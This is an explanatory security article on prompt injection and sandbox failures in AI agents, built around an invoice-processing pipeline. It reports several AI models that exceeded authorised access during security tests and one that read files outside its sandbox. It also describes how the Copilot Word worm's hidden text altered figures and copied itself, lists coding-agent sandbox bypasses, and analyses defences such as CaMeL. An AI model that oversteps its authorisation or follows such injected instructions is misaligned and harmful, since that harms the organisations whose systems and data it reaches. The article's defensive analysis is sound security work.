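OpenAI said the models were trying to complete security tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's investigation also found that training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour. OpenAI has separately described a persistent model that often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

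*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. None required a sandbox escape, because a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Three of the cases were found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious as the four. Many of those transcripts came from tasks that gave the model no reason to attack anything, so such behaviour may be more common in security tests than the larger search suggests.

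The rate was much higher in AISI's own security tests, where Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI found such actions in one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which is no longer its standard practice, so these models exceeded their instructions without breaking out of a sandbox.

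An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows less sandbox-breaking behaviour, according to Pogorelec. The improvement makes a model less likely to leave the sandbox merely because it can't open a supplier's workbook, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when the workbook's author has given it a reason to leave.

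## Can a confined run still do harm through the files it leaves behind?

An attacker may not need a sandbox escape, because the company takes the finished files out of the sandbox. In the invoice pipeline, hostile code can write anything into the report, the workbook and the chart. These files go to the finance department even if the pipeline deletes the sandbox when the run ends.

The sandbox limits only the code that runs inside it. When an employee opens the workbook, Excel runs on the employee's computer, with access to their files and usually to the internet. Another program might import the totals into the accounts, and a second model might use the report to draft a cash forecast. Both run outside the sandbox and may treat the files as the company's own work.

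### A report that copied its own instructions

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes hidden instructions that made Copilot for Word alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions were in white eight-point text. Copilot read them because it removes formatting before passing a document to the model.

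TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes the test. The hidden text contained one instruction to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report and another to copy the hidden text into the new document and conceal it there. The stated purpose of the second instruction was to track sources and keep the page readable. Copilot followed both without telling the user.

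The attack worked if the user attached the hostile document or if Copilot found it while searching the user's OneDrive storage for relevant files, which it does in a mode called Work IQ. Smith notes in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that opening or sharing the document was not enough in the published test, and that Måløy's account contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations.

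Once the instructions are in the finished report, the attack can continue without the original document. A colleague who uses the report as a source for another report can trigger the instructions again. The attack ran no code, so a stronger sandbox would not have stopped it.

Security researchers call an attack that copies itself in this way a worm. Schneier (2024) describes an earlier worm that spread between email assistants through their replies. Willison (2026) had often seen white text used to hide instructions, but never instructions designed to copy themselves.

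How far such a worm spreads depends on how often people reuse infected reports. Suppose that employees use each one as a source for three new reports, and that the instructions copy themselves half the time. Each infected report then infects 1.5 others on average, so the number of new infections grows by half in every round. If copying succeeds only a quarter of the time, the average is 0.75 and the worm eventually dies out. The expected total, including the first report, is

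1 / (1 - 0.75) = 4 infected reports.

A safeguard that misses some copies can therefore still stop an outbreak, although it would not protect the first few reports. Halving every figure would also attract attention, especially if later reports halved the same figures again. A change to one supplier's bank account number would be much harder to notice.

### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The first fix arrived on 3 April with a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot. The fix blocked the original wording, but Måløy got a reworded attack to work on 9 April.

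The second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. Måløy reproduced the attack the next day with the newer GPT-5.6, then gave Microsoft another two weeks. The attack still worked on 28 July, 144 days after the first report, when Måløy published the findings without the exact prompts.

Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", according to TechRadar. It added that it uses safeguards at several points and keeps strengthening them, and it advised customers to review AI-generated content before using or sharing it. CyberInsider (2026) confirms that the fixes blocked Måløy's original prompts. Microsoft's statement is therefore accurate about those prompts, but it could mislead customers who want to know whether this kind of attack is still possible. No public report of a complete fix had appeared by early December.

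Måløy explains the difficulty by saying that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and the document can influence that judgement. An ordinary program that removes invisible text, such as Li's Prism, doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't follow instructions written in English.

Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) recommends reviewing documents before and after Copilot uses them, which is hard to do by eye. According to Smith, Word's Document Inspector can find text formatted as hidden, but not white text on a white background. Smith suggests copying the document and setting all the copy's text to the automatic colour, or exporting the document as plain text.

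### Files that trusted programs acted on

With coding agents, an output file can affect the host more directly. The agent works in a project folder on the developer's computer, often inside a code editor whose other parts run outside the sandbox. The editor may automatically look for Python installations, read the project's history in Git (which tracks file changes) or start tasks listed in a settings file. If the agent can change the files that control these actions, it can influence what runs on the host.

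*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws that the security company Pillar found in four coding agents. An attacker could start by hiding an instruction in a README file, a software package or a proposed code change (Techzine, *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*).

| Product | Boundary that failed, and why | Status in July 2026 |
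|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent could change the project's Python interpreter, which an editor extension then ran outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's settings by their usual location, but Git can keep them elsewhere, and an extension acted on them | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write settings that made Cursor run commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
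| Google Antigravity | The agent could write a task file that the editor later ran by itself | Google lowered the severity; Pillar lists no fix |
| OpenAI Codex CLI | An allowlist approved a Git command by name, ignoring options that could make it change files | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agents could contact Docker, which ran outside the sandbox with more privileges | Fixed |
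| Google Antigravity | The Mac sandbox allowed anything its rules didn't forbid, and the rules missed some system features | Google lowered the severity; Pillar lists no fix |

Pillar says that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That description clearly fits the first four rows. The last two concern what the agent could reach while running, and the Codex flaw was a faulty check on a command.

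In the Python case, the sandbox let the agent change the interpreter because the interpreter was inside the project folder. Cursor's extension then ran the changed interpreter while looking for Python installations. The sandbox's write rule worked as designed, but the developers had not accounted for a program outside the sandbox running what the agent wrote.

### Did the agent escape?

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* calls this "the escape that isn't one". Techzine reports that Pillar also avoids calling it a classic sandbox escape and sees it as a problem of trust, but Pillar put "sandbox escapes" in the title of its series. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place."

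The narrower view is reasonable, because a sandbox confines a process and its developer can't control every program that might open that process's files. On this view, if someone copies a script out of a sandbox and runs it, the sandbox hasn't failed. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a malicious project.

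Google's point about trust is weaker when the agent adds the dangerous file later, because a developer who decides to trust a project has judged only the files it contained at the time. Coding agents also routinely read strangers' files, so the sandbox should handle hostile instructions in a project.

The Cursor cases still count as sandbox escapes in the broad sense, because commands chosen by the attacker could run outside the sandbox even though the agent's process stayed inside. Måløy's attack doesn't count, because it changed a document without gaining access to anything the sandbox protected. It could still cost a company more than some escapes if someone made a payment based on the altered figures.

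The label matters partly because it influences who has to fix the problem. Cursor's developers supplied both the sandbox and the editor around it, so they could repair the connection between them. They did, and issued security advisories for some of the flaws. A company that writes its own program to act on an agent's files has to secure that connection itself, and the sandbox's vendor may reasonably refuse to treat a failure there as a flaw in its product.

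Vendors have also declined to count related reports as vulnerabilities, as OpenAI did in its 2024 bounty rules and Anthropic did with Armadin's report. HackingPassion reports that Microsoft closed a set of Copilot reports, including one about running commands in the sandbox, on the grounds that they didn't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Such exclusions can be sensible for a bounty scheme, but a customer whose software acts on the sandbox's files can't assume that code confined to the sandbox is harmless.

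### The spreadsheet that goes to finance

A workbook's formulas can refer to other files or, in some cases, request data from a web address, and its links can lead an employee to a fraudulent site. Office's protections may also be weaker for the company's own report than for the supplier's invoice. For example, its block on macros in files from the internet may not apply to a workbook from an internal server.

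A flaw in Excel can make the file even more dangerous. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) describes CVE-2026-26144, which let a script embedded in a workbook run without a click when software processed the file. According to TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026), an attacker could combine the flaw with indirect prompt injection to steal data through Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 10 March 2026. A sandbox with no network access would not have prevented that theft if the workbook left the sandbox and an employee opened it in a vulnerable version of Excel.

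The company should therefore check the output before it reaches finance. The safest option is to build the workbook outside the sandbox from a plain list of supplier numbers, dates and amounts. A short program written by the company can reject any entry that doesn't fit the expected format and put the rest into a standard template, which can contain the company's own formulas and charts. The program must store names and notes as text, because Excel can treat text that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

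Rebuilding the workbook is more reliable than scanning it for dangerous features. Like a blocklist, a scan can miss features it wasn't written to look for, whereas the rebuilding program copies only the values it expects. But finance loses any unusual layout or extra analysis the model produced. If the company needs the original workbook, staff can open it on an isolated computer with no access to the accounts.

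A clean workbook can still contain wrong totals. If Copilot had halved every figure, checking one supplier's total against the purchase order would probably reveal the error. But if an attacker had altered just one of 200 totals, an employee who checked 20 at random would have only a 10% chance of finding it. A program could compare all 200 with the purchase orders and flag the differences, so that staff review only those. The company must keep the purchase orders, like the original invoices, where the sandbox can't change them.

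### The report that another model reads

Suppose a second model reads the monthly report and drafts emails to suppliers about late payments. The first model may only have been able to run code in an isolated sandbox, but the second can use the company's mailbox. If a hidden instruction survives in the report, an attacker could therefore gain access to a tool that the first model never had.

The company should check the report before it enters the second model's input. The company's program can pass on only the fields the second model needs, such as the supplier number, the amount and the due date, and leave out comments and free text. A hidden paragraph doesn't fit into a field that accepts only a number. If the second model needs the full report, the company should treat it as untrusted text, like the original invoices, and require approval before the model sends anything.

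Smith also recommends storing approved source documents separately from incoming files, which would reduce the chance of Copilot finding a hostile document by itself. The approved folder should accept only reports that have passed the checks, because even a report that the company's own system produced may be unsafe.

According to TechRadar, Måløy suggests recording which sources and model edits went into each generated document. This record would help a company find every report that used an infected document, though it wouldn't block an injection. The pipeline should write the record outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't falsify it.

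A model's memory can also carry instructions into later runs. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and weeks later receives a manipulated recommendation for a supplier. Clearing the output folder wouldn't remove an instruction stored in memory. An invoice pipeline can avoid this by giving the model no memory between runs.

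### The script that runs at night

The most dangerous file the pipeline could return is a program. Suppose the model writes a script to load the totals into the accounts database, and a scheduled job on the company's server runs it every night, outside the sandbox and with the database password. A malicious invoice could then get code onto that server without exploiting any software flaw, because the company has set the server to run whatever the model writes.

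The company can remove this risk by writing the import script itself and accepting data, but no code, from the sandbox. The steps for loading invoice amounts into the database rarely change, even though the amounts change every month. The pipeline should also reject unexpected file types and put the output in a folder where no other program automatically looks for scripts or settings.

If the model must write a new script, an employee should review it before the job runs it. The job can then compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from its contents, with the hash of the approved version. This detects changes made after the review, but it doesn't help if the reviewer missed something. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helper programs, where possible, under the same restrictions as the agent. For the nightly import, that means a sandbox that can connect only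 to the database, through an account that can add invoice totals but can't read or delete other records.

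## How can a pipeline be built so that a hostile file does little damage?

A company can limit the damage by assuming that a file will sometimes fool the model and restricting what the model can reach when that happens. In the invoice pipeline, the company would choose the steps before any model reads an invoice, open each invoice in its own sandbox with no network connection, and keep passwords outside the sandboxes. A hostile supplier could still misstate its own invoice, but would have great difficulty stealing or changing anyone else's.

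Podala Narasimha makes the same assumption and uses a test that Willison popularised, which checks whether a single session combines a stranger's text, access to something valuable, and a way to send data out or change something. Serious harm usually requires all three. The invoice pipeline has to read strangers' text, but for most of the run it needs neither of the other two.

### Choosing the steps before reading the file

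In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility.

One design has the model commit to a plan before reading any untrusted data. For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before opening the calendar, the model plans to read it and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email.

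The model can also write a complete program in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a system that answers questions about a database. The model writes the query and the analysis code from the user's question, and the code then processes records that the model never sees. The drawback is that the model can't check whether the results answer the question.

To write such a program for invoices, the model has to know where the amounts will be. If suppliers use the company's template, the model can learn this from an empty copy. The same program can then run every month, so an employee can review it once and the company no longer needs a model for those invoices. Hidden instructions in the invoices would have no effect, although a malicious file could still exploit bugs in the parser.

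If staff want a choice of reports, a model can pick from a short list of reviewed routines, as long as the results don't return to it. The routines also need narrow limits, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an assistant restricted to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public folder.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

Some suppliers won't use the template, so a model may have to find the total on an unfamiliar page. In 2023 Willison suggested dividing such work between two models. The first plans the work and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no tools, so a hostile invoice can only make it give a wrong answer.

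That answer could contain an instruction for the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) addresses this by restricting the reader's answers to data types such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values, with no free text. For an invoice, the reader could return an amount in pence, a date and a currency from a fixed list. Ordinary software has to enforce the format, because an instruction hidden in the document might make the model put a sentence in the amount field.

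Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Hidden text in a hostile file can get that file included in the email, but its author could have achieved that by sending a real invoice. This protection would fail if the model writing the email also read the files, because the hidden text would then reach a model with an email tool.

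Sometimes the planner has to pass on free text, such as a delivery note. The reader can store the note under a label, and the planner can use the label to specify where the note should go without receiving its text. Ordinary software then copies the text there.

### Tracking which values came from the file

Even if the steps are fixed, an attacker may influence the values they use. Suppose a program looks up Bob's email address in a shared channel and sends a message to it. An attacker who posts their own address there as Bob's will receive the message, even though the program followed its plan.

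CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses both problems. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a reading model that has no tools.
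3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the system's policies and allows or refuses the call.

A policy could require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source, which would block the message to the false address. The invoice company could require the bank account for each payment to come from its own records. A hostile invoice might cause the reader to return a new account number, but the interpreter would block the payment.

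*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives this approach a mathematical basis, with a theorem about how changes to untrusted inputs can affect outputs. In its email example, an injected prompt can't change the subject or body. The recipient's address, which comes from untrusted text, stays marked as untrusted.

Data can also leak without the program copying it. If a program contacts one website when a secret price is above £100 and another when it is below, the choice of website reveals which side of £100 the price is on. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) therefore treats everything in such a branch as dependent on the private value. Rewording is harder to track, because a summary may share no words with the text that influenced it. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and colleagues (2026) look for influence through meaning and cause, but they analyse the records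 of a finished run, which is too late to stop a theft.

*CapLite* (2026) is a simpler successor that derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. The planner commits to every action that changes something before any model reads a tool's output. Ordinary software then checks that each recipient, account and amount exactly matches one in the user's request. This works for "pay Smith £500" but not for "pay this month's invoices", because those amounts appear only in the invoices. Hostile text can still change the final answer.

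### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs with argument and ten case studies, not measured attack rates. There is more evidence for CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it in systems where one agent gives tasks to others, using 949 attacks per model in each configuration.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
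|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The newest models had little room to improve in this test, but the attacks were probably too easy for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against attackers who adapt their methods. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in the table.

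CaMeL also does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compared several defences on an agent that used a small Llama model. Reframed attacks leaked a secret in 32.5% of cases against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injections. CaMeL-style isolation prevented the leak because the model that read the hostile page had no access to the secret.

This protection makes the agents less useful. On 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's policies on data, so these losses came only from separating planning from reading.

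Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with its policies on, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 ordinary tasks. In 17 others, both CaMeL and their extended version of it blocked the plan even though there was no attack. Another 22 tasks failed under both versions because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger planner would probably complete some of those.

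The extended version, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs, so a rule can cover the whole run. For example, the invoice company could require a purchase-order check before any amount enters the report. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what CaMeLoT adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in practice.

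Planning in advance is hardest when each step depends on what the agent sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's earlier office tasks, because they had to cover whatever might appear. Leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

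Attackers could also influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. For instance, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead it to a malicious website through a step the plan allowed. An invoice program would have a similar weakness if it skipped the purchase-order check for invoices marked "urgent".

### When one agent passes text to another

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, all the attacks that still worked against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, they asked a system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that handled messages.

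The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent correctly separated planning from reading, but the agents did not keep the untrusted text marked as untrusted when they passed it to one another.

The proposed solution is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. With this change, none of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

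### A new sandbox for each file

These designs limit what a model can choose, but a pipeline still has to open the file and may have to run generated code. It should do both in a new sandbox that contains only that file, and delete the sandbox afterwards. Hostile code then has no other supplier's data to steal or change, and deleting the sandbox stops any program left running in the background. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox kept between users can carry contamination from one session to another.

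*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the model. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. A temporary agent receives only the data needed for one task, deals with outside services, and then disappears along with any instructions it has picked up. Deciding what data a task needs can be difficult for a personal assistant, but an agent reading an invoice normally needs only the invoice.

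Each sandbox should also have no network connection by default, even for address lookups, because the pipeline can copy in whatever the code needs before the run starts.

### Keys that the code never holds

If the code has to contact a service during the run, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key to that service. In Ghosh's Tracekit Box, the code receives a placeholder. When it sends a request to the approved service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified part of the request. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

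Hostile code can still use the key through the proxy while it runs. If the key permits deleting invoices, the code can delete them without having access to the key itself. The company should therefore issue a key that permits only what the task requires.

A proxy that holds the company's key may not stop code from using a different one. In Rehberger's attack on Claude, the document supplied the attacker's key for an approved service. Tracekit Box controls which services the code can contact, but not what it sends them, so a similar attack might work there. A stricter proxy would discard any key the code supplies and always insert the company's, so that uploads could go only to the company's account. For file storage, the proxy should allow access only to the company's own storage location within the approved service.

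Podala Narasimha also ties permissions to the user. The servers that run the agent's tools hold the credentials, and they allow an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. If a clerk can't change suppliers' bank details, an invoice uploaded by that clerk can't make the agent change them.

The two October 2026 papers offer different amounts of evidence. Ghosh ran 13 checks on a working system. In one, an approved test server received the real key while the code had access only to the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked a placeholder that appeared in the wrong part of a request. One of the nine faults Ghosh found and fixed could have sent a real key to the wrong site, so a proxy that holds keys is also a target.

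Ghosh's checks were scripted, and nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to get out. Ghosh also didn't measure the system's speed in detail. Podala Narasimha traces four attacks through the design on paper but reports no measurements. Tracing attacks this way can reveal a missing barrier but can't show that a barrier works.

### The invoice pipeline, rebuilt

In the rebuilt pipeline, a reviewed program reads invoices that use the company's template. The others go through these steps:

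1. The pipeline notes which supplier's login uploaded the file, then copies the file into a new microVM without a network connection. A parser there extracts the text, and the pipeline deletes the microVM.
2. A reading model without tools receives the text of that one invoice and fills in the amount, currency, date and order number.
3. A program written by the company rejects entries in the wrong format and compares the rest with the supplier's purchase order. An employee examines any that don't match.
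4. The program adds up the accepted amounts, fills in a standard workbook and sends it to a fixed address in the finance department. Payments use the bank details in the company's records.

If finance wants an unusual chart, a planning model can write code from the request and the column names. The code then runs in another new sandbox that contains only the accepted figures.

Suppose a supplier's workbook has a hidden comment written like a colleague's request. It contains an instruction for the system to send every supplier's bank details to an outside server and a note that the amounts are in thousands.

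| Stage | Old pipeline | Rebuilt pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | The sandbox also holds every other supplier's invoice | The sandbox holds only this invoice |
| Reading the comment | The model that reads it also writes the code | The model that reads it can only fill in a form |
| Looking for bank details | The model's program collects them from the other invoices | The reader has no tools and sees no other invoice |
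| Sending them out | The program uses any available connection, such as address lookups | The comment can't start a program, and the sandbox has no connection |
| Multiplying the amounts | The false total goes into the report | The amount doesn't match the purchase order, so an employee checks it |
| Producing the report | Hidden text may be copied into the workbook | The program copies only the accepted values |

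If the program accepts differences of up to 2%, a supplier with a £10,000 order could still falsely add £200 to its total. But it could do the same by printing the higher amount on the invoice, so the hidden comment gives it little extra power. Bills without a purchase order, such as electricity bills, need a different check, perhaps against earlier bills or a meter reading.

An attacker could also waste employees' time by sending files that always fail the checks. More seriously, a file could exploit the parser and then escape from the microVM, so the host should hold no other valuable data. The company that runs the reading model also receives the invoice text. Podala Narasimha counts the connection to the model as a remaining way for data to leave, and suggests limiting what the model receives.

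### Delay, price and lost tasks

Starting 200 microVMs adds at most about a minute, as calculated earlier. If the reading model took five seconds per invoice, reading all 200 in sequence would add about 17 minutes. That would hardly matter in an overnight run, and the pipeline could read several invoices at once. Tracking the origin of every value can be slower. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says existing methods add substantial running time, which makes them less practical when users are waiting.

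The reading model adds a charge for each invoice, but the old pipeline also had model charges for reading the files and writing code, often over several rounds. Staff time may cost more, because someone has to write the checks, keep the purchase orders up to date and deal with mismatches. If 5% of the 200 invoices needed five minutes each, the work would take 50 minutes a month.

The pipeline also loses some useful information, because the form has no field for an early-payment discount or a note that a delivery was incomplete. The company can add fields for common cases, but the pipeline will still miss anything that has no field. A reader could write free-text comments that go to an employee rather than to another model. However, a hostile invoice could make those comments misleading, and Podala Narasimha says only careful review can control that risk.

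### Approvals that people still read

Coding agents such as Cursor and Codex ask users to approve commands and file changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that attackers can make a harmful command look innocent. If the old pipeline handled 200 invoices a month, ran five programs for each, and asked for approval before every program, an accountant would face 1,000 requests a month, mostly for harmless code that the accountant couldn't judge.

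The rebuilt pipeline would instead ask an accountant about the ten mismatched invoices, showing the amount on the form beside the amount on the order so the accountant can answer. Podala Narasimha recommends that each approval apply only to the exact action shown and expire after a time, so a hijacked agent can't use it for something else.

The pipeline should also refuse an action if nobody responds to the request for approval. In Tracekit Box, a connection to an unlisted site fails unless a person approves it within two minutes, which suits a process that runs at night. Zhang and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid or disable security measures that are too burdensome, so asking for approval less often can make the system safer.

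### What a small team can manage

A team of two or three can adopt most of the rebuilt pipeline without running CaMeL. It can use a hosted sandbox service, start a new sandbox for each file, switch off the network and leave out all credentials. It should then test whether code inside the sandbox can look up an outside address or contact a storage service, because a "sandbox" setting may still allow both. The form, the purchase-order check and the fixed recipient need only ordinary programming.

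A credential proxy is worth the effort only if the code has to contact a service while it runs. Tracekit Box is free and open source, but it is a first release and needs a Linux machine with hardware virtualisation. Podala Narasimha's design suits companies that already run Kubernetes and have staff to keep its many policies consistent.

CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that can send email or make payments and handles requests too varied for fixed routines. A small team that can't maintain CaMeL can let the assistant read strangers' files or use the company's mailbox, but not both in the same session.
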